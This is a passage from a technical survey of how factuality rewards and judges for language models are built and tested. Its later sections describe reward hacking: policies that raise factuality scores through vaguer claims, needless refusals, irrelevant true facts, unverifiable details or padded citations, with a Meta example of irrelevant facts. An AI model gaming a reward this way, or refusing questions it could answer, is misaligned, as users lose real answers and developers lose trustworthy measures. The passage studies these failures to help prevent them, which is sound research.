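Newer and far larger models also detect injected errors more easily than real ones. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could mark the wrong words in long descriptions of 1,000 images, including film posters, charts and screenshots. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the descriptions, and human annotators' corrections showed where the real errors were. Another model then injected new errors into the corrected versions.

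The table gives F1 for individual words:

| Model | Injected errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The gap shows that the two kinds of error differ greatly in how hard they are to detect, even when the model can see the image. It doesn't show a failure to transfer what the models had learned, because nobody had trained them on injected errors for the task. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to injected errors being local changes to a clean text, while real errors are tied to how the model wrote the description.

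Part of the gap could come from the scoring, because about 37% of the real descriptions contain no error. If the researchers averaged F1 over all descriptions and gave the error-free ones a 0, excluding those would raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's score only from 0.12 to about 0.19.

To make the injected errors harder to detect, the researchers had GPT-5.2 look for them after each round of injection, using the description without the image. They removed the errors it caught and used its explanations to guide the next round. When GPT-5.2 could also see the image, its score on the injected errors fell from 0.63 to 0.43 after two rounds, and a third made no further difference. Its score on real errors was 0.05, so the filtering closed only about a third of the gap. The same was true of a smaller Qwen model. A developer could filter training pairs in a similar way, but the remaining errors would probably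 still be easier to detect than real ones.

The real errors were Gemini 3 Pro's own, so its result is the closest to an on-policy test. It had the second-best score on injected errors but tied for fourth on real ones. The top scores differ by only a few hundredths, so this is at most a hint that models are worse at finding their own mistakes.

Models that did well on injected errors also tended to do well on real ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two F1 scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests can stand in for real ones when comparing models. That seems right for telling strong models from weak ones, but it is less certain for choosing among strong ones, because Qwen3.5 moved from third place on injected errors to first on real ones. Synthetic scores also can't be used to estimate how many real errors a model will find.

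### The dispute in translation

Machine translation researchers have argued over synthetic errors for some years. *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, October 2026) reviews this work and reports that Guerreiro and colleagues argued in 2023 that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from the hallucinations of translation systems. Guerreiro and colleagues also found that the system's own confidence often detected real hallucinations about as well as more complex measures that use a reference translation.

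Obeysekara and Jayatilleke nevertheless trained their detector for Sinhala-to-English translations on synthetic errors. On new synthetic errors, it had an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.880 for the translation system's confidence. Synthetic tests may therefore understate how useful confidence is, though the two studies used different languages and compared different methods.

The paper's most useful contribution is a check for artifacts. The trained detector was given the same English translations, but with the Sinhala originals removed or replaced with unrelated ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.970 to between 0.51 and 0.54, close to chance. It also flagged every correct translation paired with the wrong original, compared with 4.5% of those paired with the right one, so it was clearly using the source. But a second detector, trained without any Sinhala text, still reached 0.850, so the synthetic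 errors had left many traces in the English.

The same check would work for a judge that reads evidence, but not for a closed-book reward model, whose knowledge is in its weights and can't be removed for a test.

The check also doesn't show that the detector finds real errors. When Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran it on the output of eight translation systems, it flagged between 3% and 29% of each system's sentences. No one had labelled these translations, so the share of correct flags is unknown. The researchers warn that thresholds chosen on a test set where half the examples are errors produce too many flags on real output.

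### HalluPeer and the cost of false alarms

The best evidence that training on injected errors can transfer comes from *HalluPeer*, which appeared in September 2026. Its detectors had already coped well with a new error-writing model. For a test on real errors, two experts read 1,161 human-written reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2024 and compared them with the papers. They found false statements about the paper in 20 of the reviews. The researchers then ran detectors trained only on synthetic errors in reviews for another conference, alongside models without such training:

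| Detector | Reviews with errors flagged (of 20) | Other reviews flagged (of 1,141) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on injected errors | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on injected errors | 16 | 264 (23.1%) | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 (34.0%) | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

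The trained Qwen3-32B found all 20, but only 20 of its 272 flags were right. The share of flags that are right is called precision. If a share $\pi$ of texts contain errors, and the detector flags a share $d$ of these and a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $\pi$ is 20/1,161, or 1.7%, $d$ is 1 and $f$ is 0.221, which gives a precision of 7.4%. If half the reviews had contained errors, as in many test sets, the same detector's precision would have been 82%.

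All these figures count whole reviews, so a review with a real error counts as a success even if the detector flagged a correct sentence instead of the error. The trained detector flagged more than a fifth of the reviews without errors, so one or more of its 20 successes may have happened this way. The sample of 20 is also small. A detector that catches only 83% of such reviews would still have about a 2.5% chance of catching all 20.

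After training, both Qwen models found more errors and raised fewer false alarms, so the training didn't simply make them flag more or less often. However, the larger model detected errors in only one more review than before. Most of its improvement came from raising a quarter fewer false alarms.

Moving from synthetic to real reviews also affected false alarms more than detection. With the same training data, Qwen3-32B found 85% of synthetic errors in NeurIPS reviews, and its precision implies a false-alarm rate of about 13%. On the real reviews it found every error, but its false-alarm rate rose to 22%, which a test that reported only detected errors would have missed. The rate may have risen because the researchers built the synthetic set from reviews whose main points agreed with the paper's final assessment, so its unedited reviews were cleaner than ordinary ones.

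A separate check found similar precision. The researchers ran their detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and inspected 200 consecutive flags, of which only 11 (5.5%) were real errors. Some false alarms happened because the reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper, so the mistake was the author's.

The result also doesn't quite establish whether a reward model can detect real errors. People wrote the 20 errors, so the test shows transfer from injected errors to human mistakes. The detector also checked each review against the paper, while a closed-book reward model would have to recognise a language model's mistakes without a source.

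Claude Opus 4.7 was much more practical for finding rare errors than any of the specially trained detectors. It missed three of the 20 reviews, but 17 of its 20 flags were right, and it had no training on injected errors.

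## Judging with retrieved evidence

A retrieval-grounded judge searches for evidence and scores an answer against what it finds. It can catch a wrong birth year for Robin Collins even if neither it nor the policy has learned the right one. However, searching takes far more time and compute than a single pass through a reward model, and the judge's score may be wrong if the pages it finds are inaccurate or incomplete.

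### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most of these judges work like SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024. Suppose the policy gives this answer to the pulsar question:

> Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a graduate student at Cambridge, discovered the first pulsar in 1965. She kept the first chart recording pinned above her desk. Antony Hewish and colleagues announced it in "Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source" (*Nature*, 1968).

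The judge then goes through six steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims. The first sentence contains three: who made the discovery, what position she held and when it happened.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "She" becomes "Jocelyn Bell Burnell", and "it" becomes "the discovery of the first pulsar".
3. It sets aside claims that don't help to answer the question.
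4. It writes a search query for each remaining claim, reads the results and searches again if necessary. SAFE allows up to five searches per claim.
5. It compares the claim with the results and labels it supported, contradicted or undetermined.
6. A formula combines the labels into a score.

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jocelyn Bell Burnell discovered the first pulsar. | Histories that credit her | Supported |
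| Jocelyn Bell Burnell was a graduate student at Cambridge when she discovered the first pulsar. | The same histories | Supported |
| Jocelyn Bell Burnell discovered the first pulsar in 1965. | Pages that date the discovery to 1967 | Contradicted |
| Jocelyn Bell Burnell kept the first chart recording of the pulsar pinned above her desk. | Nothing either way | Undetermined |
| Antony Hewish and colleagues announced the discovery of the first pulsar in "Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source" (*Nature*, 1968). | The journal's own record | Supported |

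A strict relevance check would remove the claim about the desk before the search. Some check of this kind is useful because, as Amatya and colleagues found, a score based on supported and total claims otherwise rewards true but off-topic claims as much as relevant ones.

The score also depends on how finely the model splits the answer into claims. Here the evidence supports three claims out of five, or 60%. If the model split the last claim into title, journal and year, the same answer would have five supported claims out of seven, or 71%.

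The rewriting step matters because many sentences are unclear on their own. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) took examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and had a language model decide whether each statement was clear enough to verify without its context. They discarded about 42% as unclear, including "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" refers to.

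Claims that something does not exist are also hard to judge. *RankJudge* (2026), a method for generating tests of judges, prompts the model to extract such claims only if the source directly contradicts them, because a text can rarely confirm an absence. The right answer to the question about Bell Burnell's 1963 pulsar paper is that no such paper exists, so a judge following that rule would find little in the answer to credit.

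### Two ways to combine the verdicts

Suppose the judge compares two answers. One has the wrong year but no other faults. The other has the right year, but adds that Bell Burnell kept the first chart recording above her desk and showed it to every visitor, two claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. One formula scores an answer by the share of its claims that the evidence supports. Another gives 1 point to an answer if the evidence contradicts none of its claims and 0 otherwise, like the all-or-nothing reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*.

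| Answer | Supported | Contradicted | Undetermined | Share supported | No contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Right year, two invented details | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |

The first formula ranks the answer with the wrong year higher, and the second ranks the answer with the invented details higher. The formula in *Think Through Uncertainty* gives 1 point for each true claim and subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim. If undetermined claims earn no points, it can produce either order, depending on the penalty. With a penalty of 0.4, the answer with the wrong year scores 1.4 and the answer with the invented details scores 1.6. With any penalty above 0.5, the answer with the wrong year scores higher.

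Many systems use only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported", so a wrong year and an unconfirmed detail count the same. Tests of judges can also discourage them from labelling a claim undetermined. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) lets a judge answer "uncertain" but never counts that answer as correct. Choosing a judge by this measure of accuracy alone would favour one that guesses.

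### Search or a better prompt

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tests how much search helps a judge that compares two long answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each of 100 prompts. The researchers planted one to three errors, such as wrong names, numbers or dates, in one answer of each pair and corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other. In one pair, the answers differ on whether the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys or nine.

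Their fact-checking tool follows SAFE's steps but leaves out the relevance check. A language model then reads both answers and all the results, and picks the better answer. The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the answer without planted errors:

| Prompt for the judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: choose the better answer | 63% | 81% |
| Detailed: write an answer first, then compare | 78% | 80% |

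The two systems with search were almost identical. They used the same searches and the same final comparison, and the original prompt mattered only when the system decided that no tool would help, which happened for about 2% of the data. So although search appears to help the simple judge a great deal and the well-prompted one hardly at all, the experiment compares one searching judge, at about 80%, with two judges that rely on memory. It doesn't show how well the detailed prompt would work if the model could also read the evidence. With 100 pairs, the difference between 78% and 80% could easily be chance.

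The better prompt added 15 points without any retrieved evidence, so GPT-4o must already have known many of the facts the researchers changed. The test may therefore understate the value of search for natural errors, which tend to occur where a model's knowledge is limited. It could also overstate that value, because a search can often correct a wrong name or date, while some natural errors concern details that no web page mentions. Some labels may also be wrong, because an answer without planted errors could still contain natural ones that the researchers missed, and a judge that found them would lose credit.

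Three people also compared the answers. When they chose a winner, they agreed with the label 77% of the time, and they called 18% of pairs a tie. Giving GPT-4o a search tool without the step-by-step procedure brought no notable improvement. Newer models use tools much better, so this may no longer hold.

### Searching less

SAFE can make 13 calls to check one claim, eight to a language model and five to a search engine. In *EAVer*'s tests, it averaged 107 searches per answer. At that rate, a reinforcement learning step that samples 8 answers to each of 100 prompts would need about 85,500 searches.

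One way to reduce this is to check only the points on which two answers differ. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system called RewardAgent that does so. If one pulsar answer says 1965 and the other 1967, RewardAgent would look up the year and ignore the claims about Cambridge and *Nature* that both answers share. It then adds the result to the score from an ordinary reward model:

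$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the ordinary score, each $a_i$ is the result of a check, and all the weights are 1. Besides factuality, RewardAgent can check whether an answer follows instructions about length or format. It gets evidence from either Google or the language model's memory.

Peng and colleagues tested it on the chat questions from *RM-BENCH* and on the knowledge questions from JudgeBench, another benchmark of answer pairs. The ordinary reward model was ArmoRM, and GPT-4o mini did the checking:

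| Judge | *RM-BENCH*, Normal | *RM-BENCH*, Hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 76.7% | 34.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 60.5% | 15.0% | 51.9% |
| RewardAgent, from memory | 86.0% | 60.2% | 68.2% |
| RewardAgent, with Google | 84.2% | 59.7% | 60.7% |

The combination did much better than either of its parts, but search made it slightly worse on *RM-BENCH* and clearly worse on JudgeBench. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained irrelevant material. Most of the improvement seems to come from identifying the differences and checking them one at a time. When the researchers replaced these steps with a single score from GPT-4o mini, accuracy on *RM-BENCH* fell from 73.1% to 54.0%. As in the test by Findeis and colleagues, a judge model can evidently contain a fact and still fail to use it until it is directed to the right claim.

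Peng and colleagues also used a version of RewardAgent built on smaller open models to choose training pairs from a 7-billion-parameter policy's own answers. The policy's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was 54.8% before training and 55.3% afterwards. After training on pairs chosen by ArmoRM instead, it was 51.6%.

Checking differences is less convenient when the policy writes many answers to each prompt, since comparing every pair among 8 answers takes 28 comparisons. In *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead search for evidence before training starts. Their program collects passages relevant to a question, extracts short factual statements from them and marks each statement as vital or merely useful. A 4-billion-parameter model then labels each statement as supported, partly supported or not supported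 by the policy's answer, and the reward is the weighted average of these labels. Developers can reuse the statements for every answer to that question.

This reward measures whether the answer contains the expected facts, so it doesn't penalize false additions. If the expected facts include the year 1967, an answer that says 1965 loses credit. But an answer that contains every expected fact and also claims that Bell Burnell received a Nobel Prize in 1974 still gets full marks.

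### Learning when to search

A judge can also learn when a search is worthwhile. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare two long answers using search tools for Wikipedia, research papers and medical literature. To make each of the 27,000 training pairs, a language model wrote a question about a document, then answered it with and without the document. The answer written with the document was labelled as better. As in PsiloQA, the errors come from withholding the source, but there was no check that the answer written without it was wrong.

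When OpenReward chose the right answer during training, it received a reward, plus a bonus if it had also used a suitable tool. Without the bonus, it mostly stopped searching. When it received the bonus regardless of its final choice, it searched far too much.

The test pairs came from the same procedure, with 500 questions about Wikipedia articles, 500 about science and 1,000 about medicine:

| Judge | Search | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine |
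|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| RM-R1, 7B | No | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% |
| RM-R1, also trained on the 27,000 pairs | No | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% |
| OpenReward, 7B | Yes | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |

OpenReward did much better than the other judges, but it is unclear how much of its lead comes from checking facts. DeepSeek-V3.1 without search chose the "better" medical answer only 33% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It must have systematically favored some feature of the answers written without the document, perhaps their length or style. Training on the pairs also raised RM-R1's average from 54% to 68% without search, which suggests that the text contains cues to the label that OpenReward could also learn.

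OpenReward averaged 78.5% on two general benchmarks with other kinds of pairs. The best competing model, RRM-7B, averaged 78.1%, though it had trained on 420,000 examples.

*EAVer*, from September 2026, presents a newer judge designed to check a single answer with as few searches as possible. It groups claims about the same subject and rates its confidence in each claim. If its confidence is high for the whole group, it judges those claims from memory. Otherwise it searches and writes a short note on the results, which it uses to judge every claim in the group. It learned this procedure from 1,447 worked examples by Claude Opus 4.8, which had access to the correct labels.

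The researchers compared it with earlier judges on two datasets of long answers, VeriFastScore and FaStFact-Bench. People labelled FaStFact-Bench. The earlier judges included one also called VeriFastScore, which searches sentence by sentence, and FIRE, which keeps searching until it can decide a claim. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Judge | Searches per answer | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | Unsupported claims accepted, VeriFastScore | Unsupported claims accepted, FaStFact-Bench |
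|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 64% | 66% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 64% | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer, Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 42% | 36% |

At 3.1 searches per answer, the training step with 800 answers would need about 2,500 searches instead of 85,500. EAVer also had the highest macro-F1 on both datasets, but it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. On the human-labelled dataset, Claude Opus 4.8 came within 0.02 of EAVer's macro-F1 without searching, while SAFE, running on the older GPT-4.1, did worse than both despite its many searches.

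Skipping searches brings back part of the closed-book problem. EAVer was right about 85% of the claims it rated high-confidence, but it never searched for many of the other 15%. If the judge and the policy share a base model, these may include the policy's most common errors. A developer could look up a random sample of the confident claims to see how often this happens.

### Training the comparison step on manufactured errors

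The fifth step of the procedure, comparing a claim with a passage, needs much less knowledge than judging an answer from memory. Manufactured errors are well suited to teaching it, because a developer can change the evidence instead of the claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes one way to do this:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim written by a person into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
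3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document that leaves out one of the sentences. If a further check confirms that the remaining information doesn't establish the fact, this document counts as not supporting the claim.

For example, the claim "The discoverer of the first pulsar studied at Cambridge" could be supported by the sentences "Jocelyn Bell Burnell discovered the first pulsar" and "Jocelyn Bell Burnell was a graduate student at Cambridge" together. A document with only the first sentence doesn't support the claim, although the claim is true. The same claim therefore appears with both labels, and a model can infer little about the label from the wording alone. This removes many of the artifacts that cause problems in closed-book training.

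A second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence, and a program removes sentences from the source one at a time. GPT-4 then judges whether the remaining text still supports the summary.

The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from ANLI, a collection of statements that people wrote to fool earlier models. After training on this mixture, a model with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4's accuracy across ten datasets at about 1/400 of the cost. Most of the claims in those datasets came from language models, with no errors deliberately inserted. This is further evidence that manufactured examples can teach a model to detect natural errors, at least when it is given the right passage.

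The low cost matters because checking even a short text can take many comparisons. According to *MiniCheck*, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports a separate test in which MiniCheck was 83.1% accurate and GPT-4o was 84.3% accurate.

Larger models do better on harder cases. Seo and colleagues reviewed 1,749 benchmark examples and found that 117 had wrong labels and 159 were ambiguous. One dispute was over whether "Red Devils" and "United" mean the same football club. After they corrected or removed these examples, a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine models. It had ranked higher partly because its answers matched debatable labels. It did particularly badly on claims that require several steps of reasoning, but training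 it on extra synthetic examples of such claims improved it without harming its other results.

Developers can also tailor manufactured errors to a subject. *FISCAL* (2025) trains MiniCheck on synthetic financial claims to catch wrong figures. *InFi-Check* (2026) makes nine false versions of each claim, introducing an error in a different way each time. This puts the errors back into the claims, where the wording may reveal them.

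### Missing and misleading pages

A failed search can mean that a claim is false or that the evidence is inaccessible. Naboulsi had to separate these cases when checking citations. A program first looked up each citation in databases of papers and court decisions. A language model with web search then rechecked those that the program had labeled fabricated or unverifiable.

On 50 citations, the database lookup alone agreed with Naboulsi's own labels 46% of the time, largely because it couldn't distinguish works that don't exist from works its databases don't cover. Adding the judge raised agreement to 96%. But 88% of the citations were real, so a judge that accepted every citation would have reached 88% agreement.

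Naboulsi therefore labelled another 150 citations, chosen to include more fakes. Agreement was 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for accepting everything. The two samples came from different models' answers and Naboulsi labelled the second under stricter rules, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the judge got worse. The second sample does show where the errors occurred:

| Decision | Correct | Wrong |
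|---|---|---|
| Judge called the citation fabricated | 48 | 12 |
| Judge called the citation real after the lookup had not confirmed it | 43 | 2 |
| Lookup called the citation real, so the judge never saw it | 12 | 8 |

The judge's mistakes were mostly false alarms, while the lookup tended to accept citations it should have rejected. Naboulsi later had the judge recheck 6,852 citations that the lookup had accepted. The judge reached no verdict on 188 of them, and in at least 45 of these cases its reasoning mentioned blocked pages or similar obstacles. Medical citations were the most likely to remain undecided, apparently because of paywalls. For court cases, the judge tended to quickly confirm that a case of that name existed and then stop.

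CiteTracer also flagged some correct references. The risk of this error is greatest for little-known subjects, because any source covers them thinly. *Beyond Math and Code* gives the same warning about its own text collection.

Judges that check claims instead of references often make the opposite error and accept unsupported claims. *EAVer* reports high rates of this error. A search for a false claim usually finds pages on the same subject, which the judge can mistake for support, whereas a search for an invented paper may find nothing. *EAVer* uses the example of a claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. A page may mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which makes the year easy to misread.

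Pages can also be too old. Ma and colleagues discard passages that predate the subject of the question, such as articles about earlier phones when the question is about the iPhone 17 Pro. OpenReward's Wikipedia search used a 2018 copy, so it would find nothing about later events.

### Verdicts that changed during the run

A retrieval-grounded judge can also change while it is in use. Naboulsi's judge checked 31,980 citations, and the order of its records shows three distinct periods:

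| Period | Citations | No recorded checking | Called fabricated | Called unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16,500 | 1.6% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Second | 7,500 | 12.9% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Third | 7,980 | 1.1% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

The mixture of models, questions and instructions hardly changed between periods, so a change in the citations probably doesn't explain the shift. In the second period, the judge more often gave a verdict without checking anything. In the third, it again checked as much as in the first, but the share of citations it called fabricated stayed high. Naboulsi could not establish the cause.

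Naboulsi had the judge recheck 500 citations from the first two periods with the same prompts, and about one verdict in six changed. Only nine citations switched between "real" and "fabricated", and most of the other changes were from "unverifiable" to one of those two labels. How a reward scores unverifiable claims therefore affects its stability. If it gives "unverifiable" and "fabricated" the same score, many of these changes no longer affect the reward, but true claims without accessible evidence then count as false.

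In GRPO, a shift in the judge's scores does little harm if it affects all answers equally, because the algorithm compares answers within a group that the judge scores at about the same time. A shift that mainly affects answers citing paywalled journals would still distort training. Comparisons between policies that the judge scored weeks apart are also unreliable. Developers can detect such shifts by having the judge regularly recheck a fixed set of hand-labelled claims. Saving the pages the judge read, with dates, would help find the cause.

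### Memory and evidence compared

A closed-book reward model can score every answer during training, while a retrieval-grounded judge checks a sample, including some claims that the reward model rates as safe. The speeds in the table come from the earlier comparison between a truthfulness reward model and FActScore.

| | Closed-book reward model | Retrieval-grounded judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name or date on a well-known subject | Usually catches it, if training or the prompt draws attention to the fact | Usually catches it |
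| Wrong detail about an obscure person | Often misses it, especially if it shares the policy's base model | Catches it if an accessible page gives the right detail |
| Invented paper | Relies on the papers it has memorised and on how the reference looks | Catches most, but may also flag real papers that it can't find |
| Real paper that doesn't support the claim | Has to know what the paper contains | Has to read the paper, which may be behind a paywall |
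| Claim without evidence either way | Judges by plausibility or level of detail | Can label it undetermined, and the formula decides the penalty |
| Recent event | Knows nothing about events after its training | Catches errors if its sources are up to date |
| Cost per answer | One pass through the model | About 3 to 107 searches, plus calls to a language model |
| Speed | 127 seconds per training step | 1,056 seconds per training step |
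| Stability | Fixed until someone retrains it | Can change with web pages, search tools and the judge model |
| Characteristic mistake | Accepts a falsehood that the policy also finds plausible | Rejects a real work it can't find, or takes a related page for support |

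## Optimising a language model against the factuality reward

A fixed test shows how a reward model scores answers collected in advance. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new answers, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more common. If the reward model overrates a rare kind of answer, the policy can end up giving it nearly every time.

The usual training objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, has a known solution:

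$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model gives every answer the same score, except for one kind that it scores 1 point too high. If that kind makes up 0.1% of the starting policy's answers, the solution multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and its share rises to 96%. A test on 500 of the starting policy's answers would contain no example of it about 60% of the time.

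In practice, training usually stops before the policy reaches this solution, but it still moves the policy in that direction. Training on fixed pairs, as F-DPO does, is less prone to the problem because nothing scores the policy's new answers.

### Higher scores without better answers

A policy can raise a factuality score in several ways that don't help the user. With the question "Who discovered the first pulsar, and which paper announced it?", they might look like this:

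| Route | Example | Why it can score well | Sign during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer or vaguer claims | "An astronomer discovered it in the 1960s." | Little in the answer can be wrong | Claims per answer fall |
| Needless refusal | "I'm not sure who discovered it." | The answer contains no claim to check | Refusals rise on questions that the starting policy got right |
| Irrelevant true facts | Ten correct sentences about neutron stars | Each one counts as supported | Accuracy rises, but judges prefer the starting policy's answers |
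| Claims that no search can settle | "She kept the first chart recording pinned above her desk." | No page contradicts it | The share of undetermined claims rises |
| More citations | Six real papers on pulsars, one of which is relevant | The reward model associates citations with quality | Citations rise faster than supported claims |

The most effective way for a language model to raise its score depends on the reward. Rewarding the share of claims that are supported encourages the model to add irrelevant facts. If the reward penalises only contradicted claims, the model receives no penalty for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. A reward model that favours responses with more citations, like the small preference model Naboulsi trained, encourages extra references.

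### Learning to Reason for Factuality

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a project at Meta, describes a policy that gave irrelevant facts in an early experiment. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the policy answered that Wildes is an immigration attorney, offered to say more about immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about that subject. The answer scored well for both accuracy and detail.

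The researchers therefore combined three terms. If an answer makes $T$ claims and web searches support $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\ln(1+F) + \mu\,B$$

where $B$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the starting policy's answer, and 0 otherwise. Answers in the wrong format get −1. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control how much detail and relevance count.

The formula also shows why adding irrelevant facts can raise the reward. If an answer has 40 claims, 30 of them supported, then with the accuracy term alone, another claim raises the expected reward if it has more than a 73% chance of being supported. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 lowers this threshold to 65%. A well-known fact about immigration law easily exceeds either threshold, but an obscure detail of Wildes's career may not.

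The starting policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers first fine-tuned it on its own most accurate answers, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 synthetic questions. VeriScore, a method that checks each claim against search results, supplied $F$ and $T$. The original program took about two minutes per answer, so they rewrote it to run in under five seconds. The table gives averages over six tests of long answers, with GPT-4o choosing between each trained policy's answers and the starting policy's:

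| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
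| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

A developer who tracked only accuracy and detail would have chosen the reward that included both terms, which produced the least preferred answers in the table. The paper's main result, a 23.1-point fall in the hallucination rate from 55.0% to 31.9% of claims, comes from the version with $\lambda = 0$. Fine-tuning alone accounted for 10.9 of those points. With all three terms, the hallucination rate fell by about 22 points.

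The researchers also trained a policy with DPO on pairs of its own answers that differed in accuracy but had similar lengths. It reached 67.8% accuracy, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. The DPO pairs were chosen without regard to relevance, so it is fairer to compare that win rate with the 43.5% that reinforcement learning achieved with the accuracy-only reward. In this comparison, reinforcement learning still did better, but by much less.

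VeriScore also graded the final answers, though with different language models than in training, and no person checked the results. Any weakness in the method itself could have affected both training and grading.

### Binary RAR

Chen and colleagues took a different approach with their all-or-nothing reward, which they call Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward). It works as follows:

1. Before training, a program collects up to ten web pages for each prompt. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
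2. When the policy answers, the program retrieves the eight most relevant passages from those pages.
3. Qwen3-32B reads the whole answer and the passages together, and the answer earns the reward only if it finds no contradiction.

Because the judge doesn't split the answer into claims, this takes a half to a quarter of the time that VeriScore needs.

In the ICML 2026 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues add a theoretical argument showing that the reward makes answers with errors less likely without changing the relative probabilities of error-free answers. This follows from the solution at the start of the section, because every answer that passes gets the same reward and so its probability grows by the same factor. If one correct answer was twice as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards.

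A graded reward has no such property. If two good answers score 0.95 and 0.90 because the judge split their claims differently, the solution favours the higher-scoring one by a factor of $e^{0.05/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.001$, the value used for Qwen3-8B, the factor is about $5\times10^{21}$. Tiny differences in style or in the judge's mistakes can therefore determine what the policy writes.

The argument is limited to answers that the judge passes, and some of these may be false. Suppose 30% of the starting policy's answers are correct, 10% contain errors that the judge misses, and 60% contain errors that it catches. If training removes all the answers with errors that the judge catches, a quarter of the remaining answers still contain errors, and more training against the same judge will not remove them.

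The theory also allows answers to become shorter. Suppose half of the policy's answers contain 5 claims and half contain 20, and each claim has a 5% chance of being false. Short answers then make up 68% of the error-free ones. If each claim has a 30% chance of being false, they make up more than 99%. Training that preserves the distribution of error-free answers therefore still makes short answers more common, especially on subjects where the policy's claims are often false.

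On Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR reduced the hallucination rate by 39.3% for long answers and 54.4% for short ones. The table compares it with other training methods. For long answers it gives the share of false claims, and for short ones the share of questions answered wrongly when the policy could also say "I don't know":

| Training | Qwen3-8B, long | Qwen3-8B, short | Qwen3-4B, long | Qwen3-4B, short |
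|---|---|---|---|---|
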